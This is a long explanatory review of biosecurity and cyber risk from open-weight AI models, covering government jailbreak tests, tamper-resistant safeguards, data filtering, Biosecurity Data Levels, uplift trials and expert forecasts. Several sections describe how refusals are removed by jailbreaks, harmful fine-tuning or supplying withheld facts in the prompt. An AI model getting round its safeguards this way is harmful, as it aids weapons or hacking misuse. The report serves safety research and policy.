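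The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

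The two reports are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, asked for dangerous work without stating a criminal purpose. Refusals that depend on a stated criminal purpose stop people who disclose their plans, but others can avoid them by leaving out the reason.

Neither report establishes the worst case for GLM-5.2. CAISI calls its findings on safeguards a lower bound, because it used only prompts and tested no copy with the refusals removed. Its measurements of ability are a better guide to the danger from determined attackers. On a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Better refusals can reduce the danger implied by such a score if the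 model is closed, but they mostly reduce casual misuse if it is open.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, proposed a method called TAR that exposes a model to simulated attacks during training to help its safeguards withstand real ones. If this worked reliably, a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model and still limit what people did with it.

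Later tests were discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including one defended with TAR and four with other defences. They used the weights published by each defence's inventors, so errors in reproducing the methods cannot explain the results. All five defended models exceeded a harmfulness score of 0.74 under at least one attack.

Hossain and colleagues report that papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred steps. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper puts the limit even lower for defences added after pretraining, at a few dozen steps or a couple of hundred at best. Part of the problem is that inventors who try only a few attacks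 on their own defences may miss a setting that works, which an attacker could find by continuing to try.

Unlearning methods, which are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, have a similar weakness. Roland and colleagues tested one and found that a little fine-tuning mostly reversed its effect.

Casper reports that filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data made a model about ten times as resistant as earlier defences did. But a developer that filters out virology would have to pay to train a second model for a vaccine laboratory. To offer five combinations of permitted subjects, it would have to train five models.

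Roland and colleagues, who work mainly at AE Studio and Anthropic, designed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all five from one training run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network does so only about half the time. Ordinary text trains the shared part. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's ability in virology.

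A model's score for remaining knowledge is the share of training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to perform equally well. A score of 0.6, for example, means the model did as well as the ordinary model after 60% of its training. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, while separately trained models with filtered data scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. The scores on the deleted topic are well above zero because even a model that has never read about a topic can predict much of the text from its general knowledge of language.

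The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, scientific papers and code, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. GRAM again removed the chosen subjects about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training compute. When the researchers labelled only half of the data by subject, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average score on deleted subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85 (lower is better). This is a practical advantage, since no developer can label trillions of words without mistakes.

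Fine-tuning restored much less ability in the deleted subjects than it did after unlearning, and about as little as it did in the filtered models. But the attack used only 512 passages, or about half a million words and word fragments. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary and that a larger attack should recover part of the ability, even from filtered models. Nobody has reported testing GRAM against the well-funded attacker in the gpt-oss study.

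In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more thorough as the models grew, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest of them. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on harmful tasks. They also do not know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Some subjects, perhaps including hacking and ordinary programming, may be too entangled to separate.

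A model without hazardous knowledge can still use a document that contains it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats answered questions on them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Deleting a module would not prevent this, but an attacker would still have to find the right text and might not recognise it.

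If GRAM works on large models, a developer could combine open release with tiered access by publishing the weights without the hazardous modules and offering the complete model only to vetted users through its own service. The experiment is promising, but no one has yet shown that a developer can rely on GRAM for a model with dangerous capabilities.

### "No worse than what is already available"

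Developers who lack a durable safeguard usually justify release by arguing that the marginal risk is low. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar argument about another model's knowledge of chemistry, citing the "wide existing availability of comparable capability".

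The reasoning holds only if attackers can get the older model in practice, the testers gave both models the same tools and fine-tuning, and the older model is about as easy to use as the new one. A model that runs on a laptop can add risk even if it scores no higher than one that needs many processors. Thinking Machines calls matching existing models "important but not sufficient" and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

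Small steps can raise the baseline from one release to the next. Suppose a test has a margin of error of four points and every new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is not clearly more dangerous than those already available, yet after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher than at the start. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of danger without any single large step, and they advised developers to also consider absolute risk.

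The baseline has risen since then. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model failed in the simulated networks without hints. By the summer of 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step of a simulated attack, then stalled. The two organisations used different networks, so their results do not show exactly how much open models improved. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed close to American models in hacking ability. A developer who now promises to add nothing to existing cyber risk is therefore promising much less than OpenAI did in 2025.

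One careless release can also lower the standard for everyone, since later developers can cite it to justify their own. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would prevent this, because models would be judged against the limit instead of against earlier releases. But the limit would have to bind most developers able to build models that exceed it, before any of them did so.

### Real attackers

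Laboratory tests can show that someone could remove a safeguard, but they provide little evidence of how many people would then cause harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of making a weapon. A model that does well on them may still fail to guide a novice through weeks of work with living organisms. The harmfulness score in *TamperBench* and CAISI's biology measurements both record whether a model complied and how detailed its answer was, but CAISI did not check whether the biology was correct, and a convincing but wrong answer can score well in *TamperBench*.

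The attacker in OpenAI's study is also unusual. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. Someone with that expertise and a million dollars needs a model's help less than most people do. But he could publish the altered model for novices to use, and a laboratory cannot measure how likely he is to do so.

These tests also don't usually include anyone trying to catch the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of the puzzles. A criminal searching published code for flaws on his own computer could make that many attempts unnoticed, but hundreds of failed attempts on a hospital's network would probably alert somebody.

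## Experiments and proposals on withholding training data

A model trained to refuse hazardous requests still has the hazardous knowledge, so fine-tuning that removes the refusals can expose it. A developer can instead keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and the people who hold the material can decline to publish it. Both measures have a drawback, because science has gained a great deal from open data.

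### What open datasets give

Sharing a dataset lets other researchers repeat the work, check it for errors and avoid the expense of collecting the same data again. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on a public databank of experimentally determined structures. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* credits large shared collections, including those of the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, with helping scientists analyse microbial communities and develop medical countermeasures faster. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects AI tools for biology to keep depending on large datasets.

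Open data can also spread harmful material. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, compiled by the German non-profit LAION, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. The Stanford researchers could search the list because it was public, whereas outsiders cannot search the data behind a closed image generator. But the withdrawal did not affect copies people had already saved or models already trained on the images.

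Removing those images from training sets does not hinder science, because nobody needs them there. Deciding whether to remove papers on hazardous biology is harder, because the same papers help people develop vaccines.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and UK AISI, is the most thorough public test of data filtering in a language model. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology, then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models.

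Their filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and any training document with fewer than two of those terms passed without further checks. About 92% passed this way. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest and rejected those it rated too likely to be hazardous. This second stage allows harmless documents that happen to use words like "pathogen" to stay in the training data. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

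Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion words and word fragments. One was trained on unfiltered data. A strongly filtered model was trained without any document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. A more weakly filtered model used the same filtered data for the main stage, but its final stage included about half of the flagged documents, which the classifier had cleared.

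The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two harder versions. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer separately.

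When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

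Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any knowledge of hazardous biology. A business that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

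The attack was small by the standards of a serious adversary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time. For its gpt-oss study, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, enough for 20,000 runs of that size. A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, and the attacker would have to find more text, but much of what a developer filters out is still on the internet. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore strong evidence that filtering lasts longer than other safeguards, but weak evidence that it would stop someone with money and patience.

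The questions also test factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the questions do not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a task that might also require the model to interpret images or use tools.

### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model, like one with a module deleted, can still use a document that contains the missing facts. To measure how well, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract in the prompt.

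Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on the user. A model that can search the web could find much of what its developer left out, but O'Brien and colleagues expect it to add little in such cases because the user could search too. That is reasonable when the answer is in one readable document, but less reassuring when it has to be pieced together from dozens of papers, since a novice may not know which ones to read.

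The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could train one model without data on hazardous biology and connect it to a library of hazardous papers only when a vetted scientist is using it. The company would not need to train a second model, and a member of the public who got past the model's refusals would learn less about hazardous biology from it.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

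### Why hacking is harder to filter

Anthropic tested filtering on a wider range of weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its researchers used a classifier to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Filtering removed about a third of the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, without a significant loss on harmless tasks. The other two-thirds remained, either because the classifier missed relevant text or because the models could answer many of the questions using ordinary science.

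Neither study tried to remove hacking skills, and there is good reason to expect less success with them. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, so a model can learn to summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis without reading a paper on how a virus adapts to a new host. But finding a flaw in a program takes mostly everyday programming skills, such as following what the code does and noticing a case its author forgot. A developer could remove security manuals and published exploits from the training data, but a model that is good at fixing bugs would still have learned much of what it needs to find security flaws.

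The results with abstracts suggest a second difficulty with filtering, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, and someone searching for software flaws can put the program itself there. An attacker who wants to grow a virus needs facts about it that someone first had to discover in a laboratory, whereas for many attacks on software the most important facts are in the code, which anyone can read if the program is open source.

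GRAM's results on cybersecurity are inconclusive, because a model can become worse at predicting security articles and still be able to break into a computer. Filtering is therefore a more promising safeguard against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. Filtering to prevent cyberattacks may not be realistic for a company that sells a coding assistant.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The AI model Evo 2 trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. It learned to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can use what it learned to estimate the effect of a mutation.

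Evo 2's developers wanted to let anyone download the model without giving everyone a tool for designing dangerous viruses, so they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They kept the genomes of bacteria-infecting viruses, which are useful in medicine and do not infect people. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on Evo 2, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that its performance on the excluded viruses was effectively random.

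EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, ran a more direct test by training one version with viral proteins and another without them. The version without them did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers had only the filtered model, so they had to compare its results on viruses with its results on other organisms.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that several of them had since fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, which were some of the data withheld from its original training. The fine-tuned model was better than the original at predicting other such sequences, which it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Fine-tuning therefore restored at least part of the ability. It is hard to say how large a part without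 an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and predicting a sequence is still a long way from designing a virus that works.

Fine-tuning a model like this takes expertise that some attackers would lack. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who knows very little biology could use an unfiltered model that was good at designing viral genomes to generate thousands of candidates, though testing them in a laboratory would still take a lot of work. That person might be unable to fine-tune Evo 2, but a computational biologist probably could.

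Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out that others can fine-tune a model on data its developer left out. Excluding data therefore works mainly against people who cannot fine-tune the model or cannot get the missing data, most of which is online. The article also quotes Pannu as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to make their best guess.

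### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, Pannu and eleven others propose restricting a narrow set of pathogen data before AI developers can get it. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed an appeal for controls on access to data, intended to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons. They endorsed the general idea, while the details come from Pannu's group.

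Pannu gives two reasons for controlling data instead of models. Academic biologists build on one another's open models, so restricting the models would disrupt their work and meet strong resistance. Producing the most worrying data is also expensive and requires a laboratory and trained staff, so few people do it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if attackers could not get the data they needed for fine-tuning, developers would have less reason to keep their models closed.

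The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | An account, with logs and download limits |
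| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening beforehand and the strictest security |

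The rules would apply only to newly created data. The upper levels mainly concern functional data, which links changes in a virus's genes to changes in what it does. Pannu guesses that 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the two highest levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most, but she says nobody has the numbers to check this. BDL-1 is still broad. It covers the genome of any virus that infects a plant or animal, so someone studying a tomato virus would need an account.

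Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to classify their data before collecting it, ideally with a simple online tool. A committee at their institution or in their region would check the decision by a fixed deadline. The most worrying experiments would go to a new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research. Its members would include experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. The Board would also write the rules, which would apply to both private companies and laboratories with government grants.

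The institutions that hold the data would screen prospective users. Pannu expects universities and large research collaborations to run the secure environments to government standards, because researchers have often been unhappy with those that governments built. A scientist who wanted BDL-3 data would explain what kind of model they planned to build and why. They would then send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay in the secure environment, because publishing them would reveal much of the restricted information.

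A scientist who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body. This responds to problems with American controls on human genetic data, where committees can take months to consider a request, some decisions have looked arbitrary to scientists, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Deadlines and appeals would help, provided someone pays for enough reviewers, because an understaffed committee may meet its deadline by refusing anything complicated.

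*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the levels with a separate proposal for controlling finished biological tools. It notes that scientists already work under similar rules for medical records. OpenSAFELY, a British platform set up in 2020, lets researchers analyse the records of about 95% of the UK population without seeing them. Such platforms have not yet had to support the training of large AI models, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use. The United States would also have to organise the biological data it already holds, which Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes as fragmented. Judd proposes a single tiered framework to replace the agencies' incompatible agreements.

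The scheme also makes a more basic assumption, that a model needs functional data to learn the most dangerous abilities, and its designers acknowledge that this is uncertain. Several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If future models can work out function from sequences, the strictest controls will be on the wrong data, and the sequences that matter will be at BDL-1 or already public. The levels would also achieve little if laboratories in other countries published the same kinds of data openly. Pannu is hopeful about cooperation because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which could not easily protect its own people from it.

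### Testing the levels on COVID-19

Controls on virus data are most likely to do harm at the start of an outbreak, when scientists need to share findings immediately. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the proposal, applies it to the first months of 2020.

A Chinese researcher published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020 without asking the government's permission. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The post suggests that studies of how mutations in the spike affected infection and immunity would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

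The genome itself would probably have been classified as BDL-1. Opening an account to download it takes minutes, so the restriction would barely have delayed users. Requiring scientists to classify data before collecting it, and to have a committee review the decision, could have caused a much longer delay. A scientist who published without his government's permission might not have waited for a committee, but others would have.

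Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the objection and proposed that expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, when immediate data is especially important for public health. The blog post replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most. In January 2020 nobody knew that the virus would cause a pandemic, and a panel might not yet have met. The exception applies to a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak", but people were still trying to find out whether the outbreak was significant.

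Pannu's account of the vaccines offers a partial defence. She says that designing them on a computer was very fast, and that trials, approval and distribution took far longer. A few days' wait for data would therefore have added little to the total time. But the later steps could not begin until the design was ready, so a delay at the start could postpone them all.

The proposal should also be compared with the data sharing that existed in 2020, which was not perfectly open. Yehudi, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed fifteen data professionals around the world for *COVID-19* and found that arrangements for sharing information varied and that many early efforts were inadequate. A well-run secure platform might have served some researchers better than what they had. OpenSAFELY, which began in 2020, shows that restricted access can be compatible with outbreak research, at least for medical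 records.

Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of research done long before the outbreak on the related virus that caused SARS. Under the proposal, new findings of that kind could be classified as BDL-3 between outbreaks. A vaccine company would then need approval in advance, because applying only after people fell ill would delay its work.

An exception that took effect automatically would be faster than a panel. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority reported an unexplained cluster of severe illness, unless the panel voted to keep them. But nobody can recall data once it is public, and most clusters do not become pandemics. If every false alarm led to the release of detailed findings on how a virus escapes immunity, the controls would gradually lose their purpose. Instead, genomes could become public automatically,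 while functional data stayed in secure environments that vaccine developers already had permission to use.

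## Trials with human participants and expert forecasts

Withholding data or weights protects people only if a model would make someone more able to do harm. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it would. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. But a novice given the right answer may still contaminate the sample. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't.

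### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most enthusiastic might all choose the group with the language model, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for an effect of the model. The control group gets the internet but no language model, so the trial measures only what the model adds.

Novices can't safely practise on a dangerous virus, so researchers use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. In a careful trial, the people who judge the results don't know which group a sample came from. The researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, so they can't pick a more flattering one later. Participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may still affect how they perform.

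### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with part of the funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous questions.

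The tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and inserting DNA into cells so that they produce adeno-associated virus, which cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

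Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). It also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
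| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. If models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. When Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, that probability fell below 5%, but people who stay to the end of a trial may not be typical. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA.

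### The result in head counts

Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of that group's success rate to the control group's. Given the control group's rate, this interval corresponds to between about one and 13 successes among the 77 people with models. One success would mean that models reduced a novice's chances, five that they made no difference, and 13 that they more than doubled those chances. The difference used in the marginal-risk formula could therefore be zero or more than ten percentage points, and this range applies only to the proxy task.

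The trial was too small because the tasks turned out much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control group (about 14 people) and 40.4% in the other group (about 31 people). With as few successes as actually occurred, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with an AI model as well, though the true number might be anywhere from 15 to 52. The researchers put the chance that AI models help at all at 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing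 how few people had finished. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a fivefold effect on novices unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

### Why the models did not help more

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models were also often wrong, and frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found the same problem, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

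Some participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

How long the result will hold depends on which explanation matters most. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences, and novices will probably get better at questioning them, but better text may not help much if the main obstacle was manual skill. The newest models the participants had were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case.

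In other ways the trial was easier than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything suspicious. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project.

The trial cost $1.9 million, far less than training a leading model, but took a team of four more than a year. In the account published by METR, one of its authors notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He therefore proposes large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open weights.

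### Trials on computer tasks

Novices gained far more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one set of virology questions, according to the Hindustan Times article, experts scored 22%, novices with models 28% and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%, so many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

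The trial was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and a few found some of the questions online. The estimate is also for answering questions rather than laboratory work, and the models Active Site's participants used were good at answering such questions. The gap between this trial's fourfold estimate and Active Site's 1.4-fold estimate suggests that high scores on biology tests overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

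A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that users with a basic university education in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A small benefit to them might also matter more, since they have fewer obstacles left. According to METR's account, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

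### Which trials tested open weights

The first trials appeared before models could do much of this work. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. They asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version the researchers had trained not to refuse gave some participants nearly all the key information. No group used the internet alone, so it is unknown whether a search engine would have given them as much.

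Two trials in 2024 did include such a group. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small groups plan a biological attack with or without a model and found no measurable difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. According to The Decoder, half were biologists with doctorates and half were undergraduates. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat neither result as definitive, given the limits of both designs.

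Companies have also run small trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold, compared with 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. Those with AI tended to do better, but each group had only five people.

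The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a later trial that compared an early version of Reflection's model Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, with only their assigned model to help them, and an expert marked the plans against a list of 14 necessary elements. The trial had few participants, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Comparing two models can help estimate marginal risk, but it cannot show how much either model helps beyond what is already on the internet. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

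Of these trials, only the 2023 hackathon clearly tested an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and that model is now very weak. Active Site's trial is the best available substitute. It used closed models with their classifiers off, which made them closer to what an attacker could get from an open release of similar ability, but nobody fine-tuned them on hazardous biology, as someone with the weights could. A direct test would give one group a current open-weight model fine-tuned in this way and another group only the internet.

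### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

Even a perfect trial would measure only whether people can do certain tasks. To estimate how often someone would cause a disaster, researchers have to rely on human judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

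| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years, and at 1.5% about once in 67. The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the row above. One safeguard is a legal requirement for companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. This would also hinder an attacker who used an open-weight model, as long as he had to buy the DNA. The other is a requirement that the leading models be closed and protected against jailbreaks. The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes that the most capable models are not openly released and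 that their safeguards work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the safeguards of the time.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Most of the experts expected no model to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 did so in April 2025.

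Forecasters have also been wrong about how people would perform, in the opposite direction. Before Active Site's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
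| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Together, the two mistakes suggest that experts underestimate how soon models will pass tests and overestimate how much passing them will translate into help for a novice.

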